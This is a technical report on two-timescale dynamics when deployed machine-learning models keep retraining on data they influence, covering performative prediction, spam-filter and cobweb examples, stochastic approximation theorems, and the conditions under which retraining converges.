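# Two-timescale dynamics when deployed models keep learning from the environment they affect

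## How a deployed model and its environment change each other

A machine-learning model is a program whose outputs depend on adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training fits those numbers to examples. A deployed model might score loan applicants for a bank, rank clips for a video site or sort messages for a mail service. Many operators keep training the model after deployment on data from its users. If the model's outputs also affect what those users do, the model and the data change each other. Mathematicians say such a system has two-timescale dynamics when one of the two changes much faster than the other. Whether the system settles, cycles or keeps drifting depends on how strongly and how quickly each side responds.

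In this report, the learner is the deployed model together with the procedure that updates it. The environment is whatever the model affects and learns from, such as users, customers, a population, or a stream of text.

### Updating a model

Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest as the parameters change. A gradient step moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and the operator controls how far by setting the step size. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ that should match a number x, and the loss is ½(θ − x)². The gradient is then θ − x, and a step of size η changes θ to θ + η(x − θ). A step with η = 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap between θ and x, while a step with η = 1 closes all of it, which amounts to discarding the old fit and refitting to the newest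 data. Repeated retraining means refitting fully each time to the data that the last deployed version produced.

Operators also choose a retraining interval, the time between one deployment and the next. Farina and Perdomo (2026) remark in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that rate, people have a week or more to get used to each version.

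Ordinary learning theory leaves out the environment's reaction to the model. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a widely used textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, compares the usual environment to nature as a scientist studies it, where apples fall whether or not that suits the scientist. Some random process generates the examples, and the learner has no influence on it. The theory relies on this assumption to show that a model that fits a large enough sample will fit new cases about as well, provided that they come from the same source as the old ones.

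The assumption that predictions don't affect outcomes is harmless for stars and apples. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace doubts about applying it to people to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity and so change the outcome it predicted. They write that machine learning nonetheless developed with a data source "impervious to any model's predictions".

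### A spam filter and its senders

The textbook's opening example, a spam filter that learns from user-labelled messages which words are typical of junk mail, fits the assumption poorly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David later acknowledge that the spammer may be trying to mislead the filter. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how this happened in the early 2000s. Early spam had predictable subject lines, so mail programs filtered on those. Once filters scanned the body of the message too, senders broke up telltale words with punctuation and meaningless HTML tags. Some filters then removed these insertions and counted them as further evidence of spam. Senders also padded their messages with ordinary English words to distort the word statistics.

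Current filters learn from their users' reactions. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Kumaran (2022), a product manager, writes that Gmail's filters learn whenever a user marks a message as spam or signals that a sender is welcome, and that they block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Senders are still changing too. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares 2.9 million recent phishing emails with an archive going back to 2015. Among fake invoices in the archive, the share that asked the victim to get in touch offline, typically by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Filters that inspect links may have contributed to this rise, but the study does not test for a cause, and at least 90% of phishing messages about user accounts still asked for clicks every year.

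A self-caused shift is a change in the data caused by the model's own deployment. It reaches the learner mixed with changes that have outside causes. Spam, for example, also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett recalls a flood of advertisements in April 2003 for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted, and cites one user whose daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

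### The running example

A pair of equations is enough to show what the loop can do. Pick one telltale word. Let θ be the weight that the filter gives it, and let x be the weight that current mail would justify: large if the word turns up mostly in spam, zero if it is equally common in both kinds of mail, negative if it is a mark of legitimate mail. The learner moves towards x by the gradient step above:

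θ ← θ + η(x − θ)

The senders notice which messages get through, and the mail changes:

x ← x + r(a + κθ − x)

The constant a is how informative the word would be if the filter ignored it. The environment's settled response, a + κθ, is the state it would reach if the model stopped changing. The update rates of the learner and the environment, η and r, are the fractions of the remaining distance that each covers in a round. In this example, the learner's update rate is its step size.

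The feedback gain κ measures how much the settled response changes when θ increases by one unit. For the spam filter it is negative, because senders stop using a word as the filter gives it more weight. Route predictions also have negative gain, because drivers crowd onto the road predicted to be fastest. Credit scoring can have positive gain. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) discusses an example in which a customer with a high predicted risk of default pays more interest and so becomes more likely to default.

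The model and the environment both stay constant when θ = x and x = a + κθ, which gives θ = a/(1 − κ). A model at this fixed point is performatively stable, meaning that refitting it to the data it produces gives the same model.

Whether the loop gets there is easiest to see if the environment reacts instantly, so that x equals a + κθ before every update (r = 1, with the environment moving first). Write e for the learner's error, its distance from the fixed point. When θ is off by e, the target x is off by κe, so the gap between them is (κ − 1)e and the next error is

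e + η(κ − 1)e = (1 − η(1 − κ))e

Each update multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 − κ). The loop settles only if this multiplier is strictly between −1 and 1, which means η(1 − κ) must be strictly between 0 and 2. Every run in the table starts from θ = 0 and uses a = 4.

| Gain κ | Rate η | Multiplier | θ, update by update | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | −3 | 0, 4, −8, 28, −80 | growing oscillation |
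| −3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | endless cycle |
| −3 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0, 1.6, 0.64, 1.22, 0.87 | damped oscillation |
| −3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | settles at once |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0, 4, 10, 19, 32.5 | runs away |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0, 0.4, 0.82, 1.26, 1.72 | runs away slowly |

### Overshoot

With κ = −3 the fixed point is 1. At the start, the word's correct weight is 4, but the filter gives it 0. A full refit sets the weight to 4. Senders then use the word so rarely that it becomes evidence of legitimate mail (x = −8), and the next refit makes the filter favor messages that contain it. Senders respond by using the word heavily, and the swings widen. Real senders cannot make a word unlimited evidence either way, so in practice the swings would grow to some limit and stay there.

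For every unit that θ rises, the target x falls by three, so the gap between them shrinks by four. Closing a gap of 4 therefore requires moving θ by only 1, a quarter of the gap, which is why η = 0.25 closes it in one step. Any larger η overshoots, and at 0.5 or above the overshoot no longer dies down.

A fixed point may therefore exist even if a given learner can't reach it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern in the 1950s by proving that if a bounded outcome responds continuously to a published forecast, some forecast comes true even after publication. In the first row of the table, 1 is such a forecast, but full refitting moves away from it.

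Economists use the same arithmetic in the cobweb model of farming, where growers plant according to the price they expect and the size of the harvest then sets the actual price. Poitras (2023), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, describes how Umberto Ricci examined Henry Moore's estimates for American potatoes in 1930. Demand fell by 0.702 for each unit increase in price, and supply rose by 0.801 for each unit increase in the previous price, so the gain was −0.801/0.702, or about −1.14. If growers simply expect the last price to continue (η = 1), every disturbance grows, and Ricci concluded that the equilibrium, once broken, "is lost forever". By the stability condition above, though, the equilibrium would be stable at any update rate below about 0.93.

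*Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena* (Nerlove, 1958) introduced to the cobweb model expectations that move only part of the way towards the latest price. Averaging past prices has a similar effect. In *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* (Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad), if growers forecast with a plain average of the last n prices, the market is stable as long as the gain is between −n and 0. With a gain of −3, for example, stability requires averaging at least four prices.

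### Runaway

An example with positive gain comes from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), in which a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Actual watch time then depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction. This is the running example at η = 1, with quality in the place of a. Suppose that κ = 1.5, so that each extra minute of predicted watch time adds a minute and a half of actual watching. The target then moves away faster than the learner approaches it. For any positive η the multiplier is 1 + 0.5η, which is above 1, so the loop diverges until something outside the equations stops it, such as the number of hours in a day.

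A smaller step size cures overshoot but only delays a runaway. The distance from the fixed point doubles in under two updates at η = 1, in about 14 at η = 0.1 and in about 139 at η = 0.01. Slower learning may even do harm by hiding the runaway. Writing about live systems at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues warn in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that feedback loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when models are updated infrequently. At η = 0.01, the distance would take several years to double on a platform with a few dozen deployments a year.

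Stopping a runaway requires a weaker gain or an added pull towards a fixed value. Hardt adds the pull through regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. With penalty strength δ, full refitting multiplies the error by κ/(1 + δ), so δ = 1 reduces the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75 and the loop settles at θ = 8. However, actual watch time at that point is 4 + 1.5 × 8 = 16, twice the prediction. If the gain is the same for every video, the predictions at least stay proportional to quality, which may be enough for ranking.

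### Drift

A gain of exactly 1 is the boundary between settling and runaway, and the multiplier there is 1 at every update rate. If a is not zero, there is no fixed point, and θ moves by ηa at every update without end. If a is zero, every value of θ is a fixed point because the data always match the model's current value, so nothing corrects random errors in θ. If each batch of data carries an independent random error of typical size 1 and η = 0.1, θ will typically have strayed by about 1 after 100 updates and by about 10 after 10,000. This slow, cumulative movement in a direction in which nothing pulls the system back is called drift.

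A gain of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but a gain near 1 behaves much the same for a long time. At κ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, an error takes almost 700 updates to halve. A model with many parameters can also show several behaviours at once. When Hardt lets the gain differ between kinds of item, the error for each kind has its own multiplier, so predictions for some videos may settle while those for others diverge.

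### Slowness and delay

So far the environment has finished reacting before each update. Real environments may react slowly or late, and the two have nearly opposite effects. A slow environment starts to react at once but covers only part of the distance before the next update (r below 1). This reduces overshoot just as a cautious learner does. With κ = −3 and a full refit every round, an environment that starts at x = 0 and moves at r = 0.4 produces exactly the damped sequence in the table (0, 1.6, 0.64 and so on). A slow environment does not prevent a runaway, because with κ above 1 the loop diverges whatever the two rates are.

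A delayed environment reacts in full, but to an old version of the model. Suppose that κ = −3 again and that each update uses reactions to the version before the current one. At η = 0.25, where the loop settled at once without the delay, θ now goes 0, 1, 1.75, 1.56, 0.86, 0.47 and swings several times before settling. At η = 0.4 the swings grow, because one round of delay has lowered the limit on η from a half to a third.

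Delay destabilizes the loop only where stability depended on a small step size. If the gain κ lies between −1 and 1 and the step size η is at most 1, each new error is a weighted sum of earlier errors, with weights whose absolute values total less than 1, so the loop settles however long the delay. In a cobweb model with a gain of −1.7 and forecasts that average six past prices, Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad found that prices settled when production took two periods, cycled almost steadily at three, and diverged at four. If the gain is between −1 and 0 and forecasts equal the latest price, the market settles however long production takes.

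## Separated timescales and two-timescale stochastic approximation

Each batch of mail gives only a noisy estimate of how informative a word is, so a learner that moves towards the newest estimate absorbs part of its error. Larger steps absorb more of the error, but smaller steps slow learning. One solution is to start with large steps and shrink them over time. Mathematicians call the theory of such updates stochastic approximation. Its two-timescale version covers two noisy updates that depend on each other and run at different speeds. It gives conditions under which one can study the faster update as if the slower one were fixed, and the slower update as if the faster one had already settled.

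### Shrinking steps

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, studied an experimenter who wants to find the input at which the average response equals a target α, but who sees only individual, noisy responses. In one of their examples, the experimenter looks for the dose to which a fraction α of subjects would respond, and each test shows only whether one subject responded. Their rule is

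dose ← dose + a(n)(α − y)

where y is 1 if the subject responded and 0 otherwise, and a(n) is the size of the nth step. If α is a half, the dose goes up by half a step whenever a subject fails to respond and down by half a step whenever one does.

The steps have to shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, because otherwise the dose could stop short of the answer. They also have to shrink fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, or the noise might never die down. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions, and Robbins and Monro proved that with such steps the mean squared error tends to zero. In the spam example, if the filter uses steps of 1/n, θ is the average of all the values of x so far.

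Most later analyses compare the updates with a differential equation, measuring time as the sum of the step sizes. With steps of 1/n, one unit of time after the 1,000th update contains about 1,700 further updates. If each carries an independent error of typical size 1, the errors together move the dose by only about 0.025, because each is multiplied by a tiny step and most of them cancel. The average movement accumulates, so late in the run the dose closely follows the equation dx/dt = α − M(x), where M(x) is the average response to dose x. If all solutions of that equation approach one point, the dose approaches it too.

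### Borkar's theorem

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, extended this method to two coupled updates. Borkar (2024) restates the theorem in a follow-up, also called *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*. The fast side x and the slow side y, each of which may be a list of numbers, follow

x ← x + a(n)(h(x, y) + noise)

y ← y + b(n)(g(x, y) + noise)

Here h and g are the average directions of movement, and a(n) and b(n) are the sizes of the nth steps. Both updates start from the same current values, x(n) and y(n). The theorem has six conditions:

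- The functions h and g are Lipschitz, meaning that a change in x or y changes them by at most a fixed multiple of its size.
- Whatever has happened before, the noise averages zero, and its expected square is at most a constant times 1 + |x|² + |y|².
- The steps a(n) and b(n) each have an infinite sum, their squares have finite sums, and b(n)/a(n) tends to zero.
- With probability 1, x and y stay within some bound.
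- For every fixed y, the equation dx/dt = h(x, y) has a single equilibrium λ(y) that attracts all its solutions, and λ is Lipschitz.
- The equation dy/dt = g(λ(y), y) has a single equilibrium y* that attracts all its solutions.

Then, with probability 1, y(n) tends to y* and x(n) tends to λ(y*), where λ(y) is the value that the fast variable x settles to when the slow variable y is held fixed.

The boundedness condition is awkward because it assumes part of what one would like to prove. For single updates, *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) derives boundedness from the stability of a related differential equation. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) derives it for coupled updates, but requires a stronger form of stability, in which the two differential equations together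 approach equilibrium exponentially fast whenever their speeds are far enough apart. The proof also allows some bias in the noise.

### Why it works

The proof uses two timescales. The fast one measures time by adding up the steps a(n). On this timescale, y moves at a speed proportional to b(n)/a(n), which tends to zero, so y eventually hardly moves over any fixed interval. The noise in x nearly cancels, as it does with a single update rule. So x nearly follows dx/dt = h(x, y) with y almost constant, and moves towards λ(y). Because λ is Lipschitz, λ(y) moves slowly when y does, and the gap between x(n) and λ(y(n)) tends to zero.

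Time on the slow clock is the sum of the steps b(n). Once x is close to λ(y), the average movement of y is close to g(λ(y), y), because g is Lipschitz. The update for y then behaves like a single noisy update with a vanishing error, and y follows dy/dt = g(λ(y), y) to y*. Since x stays close to λ(y), it converges to λ(y*).

Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, compare using two step sizes with holding the slow side fixed, running the fast side until it has nearly settled, moving the slow side once, and repeating. The second procedure is more laborious because it needs longer and longer waits between slow updates. Using two step sizes has a similar effect without the waits. How far apart the step sizes must be depends on h and g, which are usually unknown, so letting the ratio of slow to fast tend to zero is the safe choice.

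### The spam filter with steps n^(−0.6) and 1/n

Take the spam example with a = 4 and κ = −3, and suppose that the senders are the fast side, with steps n^(−0.6), and the filter is the slow side, with steps 1/n:

x ← x + n^(−0.6)(4 − 3θ − x + noise)

θ ← θ + (1/n)(x − θ + noise)

Both step sizes have infinite sums, but their squares, n^(−1.2) and n^(−2), have finite sums. The ratio of the slow step to the fast step is n^(−0.4), which is 0.16 at the 100th update and 0.025 at the 10,000th. For a fixed θ, x approaches λ(θ) = 4 − 3θ. Substituting this for x in the filter's update gives the slow equation dθ/dt = 4 − 4θ, whose solutions all approach 1. The filter therefore converges to the fixed point that full refitting moved away from.

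Between the 10,000th and the 20,000th update, the fast clock advances by about 32 units and the slow clock by about 0.7. Noise aside, 32 fast units are enough for the senders to close almost any gap between their mail and their settled response. Over the same updates, the filter's distance from 1 shrinks by a factor of 16.

For any other gain, the slow equation is dθ/dt = a − (1 − κ)θ. Separating the timescales therefore prevents overshoot, however strongly the senders push back, but a gain above 1 causes a runaway at any pair of rates. If the filter instead changes much faster than the mail, θ stays close to x and the mail follows the same equation, dx/dt = a − (1 − κ)x.

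In other loops it matters which side is faster. Let x be how far the use of some scam is above its usual level, and let θ be the filter's weight. The scam spreads by imitation and filtering reduces it, so dx/dt = 0.5x − 2θ, while the filter follows dθ/dt = η(x − θ). If the filter is frozen, x has no stable equilibrium, and an outbreak that the current weight doesn't contain keeps growing. If the filter is fast, θ stays close to x, so dx/dt is about −1.5x and the outbreak dies away. The system is stable exactly when η > 0.5.

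### Actor-critic learning

Designers of learning algorithms separate timescales on purpose. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward the actor's current way of choosing will bring. The actor then shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. These estimates describe the actor's recent behavior, so they become outdated if the actor changes too quickly. Designers usually prevent this by giving the critic larger steps. *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Konda, 1997) analyzes the algorithm in this way. As with the scam, separation can be essential. Vidyasagar gives actor-critic methods as a case where the joint differential equation is unstable at equal speeds but stable once one side is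 fast enough.

An actor-critic algorithm also resembles a deployed model in that the actor's choices affect which data arrive next. Singh, Borkar and Moulines (2026) include this effect in *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* and prove that the actor's expected reward approaches the best its permitted rules can achieve, with a shortfall of order (log n)/n. But unlike the designer of an actor-critic algorithm, who sets both rates, the operator of a deployed model sets only one.

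### How fast the two sides converge

For linear systems with independent noise, Konda and Tsitsiklis found that each side's mean squared error is eventually proportional to its own step size, where the fast side's error is its distance from the current settled response. They also give a rule of thumb for the slow side, which is to calculate its error as if the fast side jumped at once to its settled response, noise included. In the spam example, with independent noise of variance 1 in both updates, the mean squared error is about 0.29/n for the filter and 0.5/n^0.6 for the senders. After 10,000 updates, θ is typically within about 0.005 of its limit, while x is still typically about 0.045 from its target.

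These rates also require a strong enough pull towards the fixed point, which for slow steps of 1/n means a gain κ below a half. At κ = 0.9, the filter's initial error shrinks only as n^(−0.1), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many updates.

For nonlinear responses, which are harder to analyse, Thinh Doan proved a bound of order 1/n^(2/3) on the mean squared error. Chandak, Haque and Bambos (2025) later extended it to a wider class of systems in *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions*. Their bound is a constant times a(n) + (b(n)/a(n))². The first term comes from noise, and the second from the fast side's lag behind its moving target. With b(n) = 1/n, the two terms are of the same order when a(n) is proportional to n^(−2/3).

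Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, traced this limit to the way earlier proofs handled noise in the slow update. Chandak split off a running average of that noise, whose variance shrinks over time, and analysed what was left. This improved the bound to 1/n^p for fast step sizes of n^(−p), with p between a half and 1. The bound becomes 1/n if both step sizes are proportional to 1/n, but the designer then has to keep their ratio below a threshold that depends on the system. The designer doesn't need to know this threshold if the timescales truly separate.

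In June 2026, Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, determined when the slow side can reach 1/n even though the fast steps shrink more slowly. Around its settled response, the fast side fluctuates by about n^(−p/2), and these fluctuations average zero. If the slow side responds to them linearly, its responses average out too. A curved response leaves a bias: the absolute value of a fluctuation, for example, is positive on average. Sarkar and Aggarwal assume that the curved part grows at most as the fluctuation to the power 1 + ρ, where ρ = 0 allows a kink, as in the absolute value, and ρ = 1 means a smooth curve, as in the square. The slow side's mean squared error is then at most of order

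1/n + 1/n^(p(1+ρ))

and they give an example that does no better. The rate therefore changes sharply where p(1 + ρ) = 1. With fast steps of n^(−0.6), the slow side reaches 1/n if ρ is at least 2/3, while a kink can hold it to 1/n^0.6. After 10,000 updates, this is the difference between a typical error of order 0.01 and one of order 0.06. Their remedy is a third update, at an intermediate speed, that estimates the bias so that the slow side can subtract it. This restores the 1/n rate for every ρ in their simplified model, where the algorithm can observe the curved part directly. Outside that model, the algorithm would usually need to know the settled response λ(y), or have some substitute for it.

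Most of the nonlinear results require contraction, meaning that the mapping on each timescale must bring any two points closer by at least a fixed factor. *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, 2025) relaxes this for the slow timescale, where the mapping must only not move points further apart. The guaranteed rate then drops to about 1/n^(1/4), and it applies to how far the mapping would still move the slow variable, rather than its distance from a particular fixed point, because there may be many fixed points.

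| Result | Main assumptions | Fast and slow steps | Bound on the slow side's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konda and Tsitsiklis | linear updates, independent noise | n^(−p), 1/n | 1/n |
| Chandak and colleagues | contraction on both sides; noise may depend on earlier noise | n^(−2/3), 1/n | 1/n^(2/3) |
| Chandak, contractive case | contraction on both sides; noise averages zero given the past | n^(−p), 1/n | 1/n^p |
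| Sarkar and Aggarwal | stable linear part on both sides, curved part of order 1 + ρ | n^(−p), 1/n | 1/n + 1/n^(p(1+ρ)) |
| Chandak, non-expansive case | contraction on the fast side only | about n^(−1/2), n^(−3/4) | about 1/n^(1/4), for the remaining movement |

Averaging each side's successive values removes much of the fast side's disadvantage. *Convergence rate and averaging of nonlinear two-time-scale stochastic approximation algorithms* (2006) shows that when the number of updates n is large, both averages have typical errors of order 1/√n. In *Nonasymptotic CLT and Error Bounds for Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025), Kong, Zeng and colleagues proved a bound of the same order for linear systems after any finite number of updates. They also found that the averages converge fastest when the timescales are only mildly separated.

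### Deployed learners whose steps shrink

Borkar's theorem requires the step sizes of both the model and the environment to shrink over time. In deployment, at most the model's do, because the operator controls only the model's learning rate η. The environment's rate r depends on people, and their reactions don't necessarily weaken over time. Spammers, for example, don't react less to a filter each year.

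If the operator shrinks the learner's steps, η/r tends to zero, and the learner eventually becomes the slower side, however fast it was at first. The environment keeps fluctuating, but the learner averages over the fluctuations. Singh and colleagues cover environments that have finitely many states and move between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the current model. They require these probabilities to change smoothly with θ, and the environment to return to some reference state within a bounded average time under every version of the model. If the averaged slow equation is also stable, θ converges even though the environment's steps never shrink.

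The drawback of shrinking steps is that the learner gradually stops responding to outside events. Suppose an outside event moves the fixed point after 10,000 updates with steps of 1/n. With κ = 0, the filter needs another 10,000 updates to close half the gap. It needs about 1,900 if senders push back with κ = −3, and 30,000 if the gain is positive at κ = 0.5. Shrinking steps also end the drift that occurs with κ = 1 and a = 0, but θ then stops at a value that depends on chance.

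### Deployed learners with constant steps

A learner that has to follow outside changes needs steps that stay above some minimum. With constant steps it never converges. It hovers around the fixed point, at a typical distance that depends on η. Suppose again that the environment reacts fully before each update, and that each batch of data has an independent error of variance 1. The learner's distance e from the fixed point then follows

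e ← (1 − η(1 − κ))e + η × noise

If the loop is stable, the variance of e levels off at η/[(1 − κ)(2 − η(1 − κ))]. For small steps this is about η/(2(1 − κ)), so halving η roughly halves the variance. The table uses κ = −3.

| Rate η | Multiplier | Typical distance from the fixed point | Updates to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
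| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.49 | −0.96 | 1.75 | 17 |

Raising η above 0.25 makes the learner both noisier and slower to recover. Positive gains also amplify noise. At κ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the typical distance is 0.7, more than five times its value at κ = −3.

With constant rates on both sides, η/r no longer tends to zero. Konda and Tsitsiklis show that in linear systems the two-timescale calculation is still a good approximation if the ratio is small enough, but how small it must be depends on the gain. At κ = 0 the loop never spirals, but at κ = −3, with small steps on both sides, it spirals in towards its fixed point unless one side is at least about 14 times as fast as the other.

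An operator can still locate the fixed point by averaging the iterates. Bai, Doan and Romberg (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, study linear updates with constant steps and prove that the noise contribution to the average's mean squared error falls as 1/T over T updates. In one simulation they used fast steps of 0.2 and slow steps of 0.01 for 5,000 updates. But users react to the version they meet, so deploying the averaged model would change what they react to, and therefore the loop.

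### Learners much faster than their users

If a model updates daily while its users' habits change over years, the model is the fast component. It settles at the best fit to current behavior, so in the running example θ stays close to x while x moves slowly towards a/(1 − κ), or away from it if κ is above 1.

Engineers have long studied fast learners that track slowly changing conditions. Konda and Tsitsiklis point out that in this older work the learner has no effect on the conditions it tracks, and the main concern is the learner's own error. A deployed model can have a large effect on its conditions even when its error is small. Suppose that κ = 1.5 and the learner is 100 times as fast as its users. Then x diverges from its fixed point, but the gap between θ and x is only about 0.5% of the distance x has already moved from that point. An operator who looked only at prediction error would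 see a good fit throughout.

### Several settled responses

When people benefit from doing what others do, their behaviour may settle in more than one state. Suppose that users choose between two hashtags for the same topic. Let x measure how far the first is ahead, let θ be how strongly the platform promotes it, and let users follow dx/dt = x − x³ + θ. With θ = 0, they settle at x = 1 or x = −1, depending on which hashtag was ahead at the start. Now let the platform slowly move θ towards x. If users had settled at 1, the platform promotes the first hashtag more and the loop ends at x = θ ≈ 1.41, but if they had settled at −1, it ends at x = θ ≈ −1.41. The equations and rates are the same in both cases, so a little noise early on can decide the outcome. If the platform instead promoted whichever hashtag was behind, users could switch back and forth indefinitely.

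This example breaks the theorem's condition that the fast side have only one settled response for each value of the slow side. Borkar shows in the follow-up that, without this condition, the slow side obeys a differential inclusion, which gives a set of possible speeds rather than one. In the hashtag example at θ = 0, the set contains every speed from −1 to 1 on the slow clock, because it includes every weighted average of the fast side's possible resting points. This includes zero, which corresponds to users staying evenly split, although the smallest disturbance would tip them one way or the other.

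Nobody has yet found a general rule for selecting among the settled responses. There is a mathematical theory of how weak noise selects among stable states, but Borkar explains that it would need noise that fades much more slowly than the noise in these updates. To predict where such a loop will end, an operator would need to know which response the users have already settled into, as well as how they react on average.

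## When repeated retraining settles

So far, the model has had one parameter, and the environment has mostly responded in proportion to it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when full retraining settles for models with many parameters and populations that respond less regularly.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe the population by a distribution map, which assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of the data people produce once that model is in use. In the running example, D(θ) puts all the data at a + κθ. The map stays fixed over time, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution both times. This assumption leaves out changes with outside causes and any lasting effect of earlier models on the population.

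A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, D(θ). A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would produce. An operator can check stability using only data from the current model, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to models the operator has never deployed.

A biased coin shows that the stable and optimal models can differ. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, so raising the predicted probability of heads also raises the true probability. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2 and X = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, heads come up 75% of the time, and the mean squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model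 predicts 0.83, although heads come up only 77% of the time. Overstating the probability makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error to 0.1833.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a traffic example in which the two notions coincide. Suppose rain would add 10 minutes to a trip if drivers ignored the forecast, and each extra minute in the forecast deters enough drivers to save a quarter of a minute. The stable forecast adds 8 minutes for rain. Trip times in this example have no random part, so the stable forecast is always exactly right and no other model can do better.

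### Why retraining converges

Whether retraining settles depends on three constants:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the population responds. If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε. The difference between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn one set into the other by the shortest route.
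- The smoothness β limits how strongly the learner reacts to data. Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most β.
- The strong convexity γ measures how firmly the data pin down the best model. The gradient grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from the best fit.

Suppose two deployed models differ by one unit, so that their data differ by at most ε. The gradient on the second model's data is zero at the best fit to those data, so the gradient on the first model's data is at most εβ at the same point. That gradient grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the first model's best fit, so the two best fits are at most εβ/γ apart.

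If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining therefore shrinks the distance between any two models to at most εβ/γ times what it was. The distance between successive models shrinks in the same way, so they converge to a model that retraining leaves unchanged. There can be only one such model, because retraining would have to bring two of them closer together while leaving both unchanged. At εβ/γ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to this model a thousandfold, while at 0.9 this can take 66 rounds.

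In the running example, β and γ are both 1, and ε is the absolute value of κ, so the condition is that κ lies between −1 and 1. This matches the earlier result for full refitting. A penalty of strength δ, like the one Hardt used for watch times, raises γ to 1 + δ.

The condition is often much stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues used the records of 18,357 borrowers to build a simulator in which loan applicants shift some of their features by ε times each feature's weight in the bank's model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues put γ/β at about 0.01 in this simulator, so the guarantee covers only ε below about 0.01, but retraining still converged when they set ε to 100.

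One reason is that ε reflects every change in the data, including changes that don't affect the fit. Hardt shows that a model flexible enough to fit each kind of case separately is unaffected by how often each kind turns up. For example, if a platform's recommendations triple music videos' share of views, the best prediction for any given video stays the same. The distance between parameters can also be a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since neural networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

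### A loop that alternates for ever

Without a limit on the population's sensitivity, there may be no stable model for retraining to reach. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least ½ and always 1 if θ is below ½. Starting from θ = 1, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. No model is stable, because retraining always moves θ to the other side of ½. The optimal model is θ = ½, with a loss of ¼.

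Responses can jump like this wherever people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. A tiny change in the prediction can then determine whether a patient gets treated, and so greatly change the likely outcome.

Strong convexity is also essential, however weak the population's response. Suppose that θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y is εθ, with ε > 0. The only stable model is 0. But if y is even slightly positive, the best fit is −1, and if it is slightly negative, the best fit is 1. Retraining from any other starting point jumps between 1 and −1 forever, even if ε is a millionth. The learner causes this cycle by moving all the way across its range in response to a tiny change in the data.

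### Deploying after every update or after many

Full retraining assumes the learner has enough data to find the exact best fit before each deployment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied learners that receive one data point at a time. They distinguish updating a model from deploying it, because people respond only to deployed models. In greedy deployment, the learner releases the model after every gradient step. In lazy deployment, it takes many steps on data collected under the deployed model before releasing a new one.

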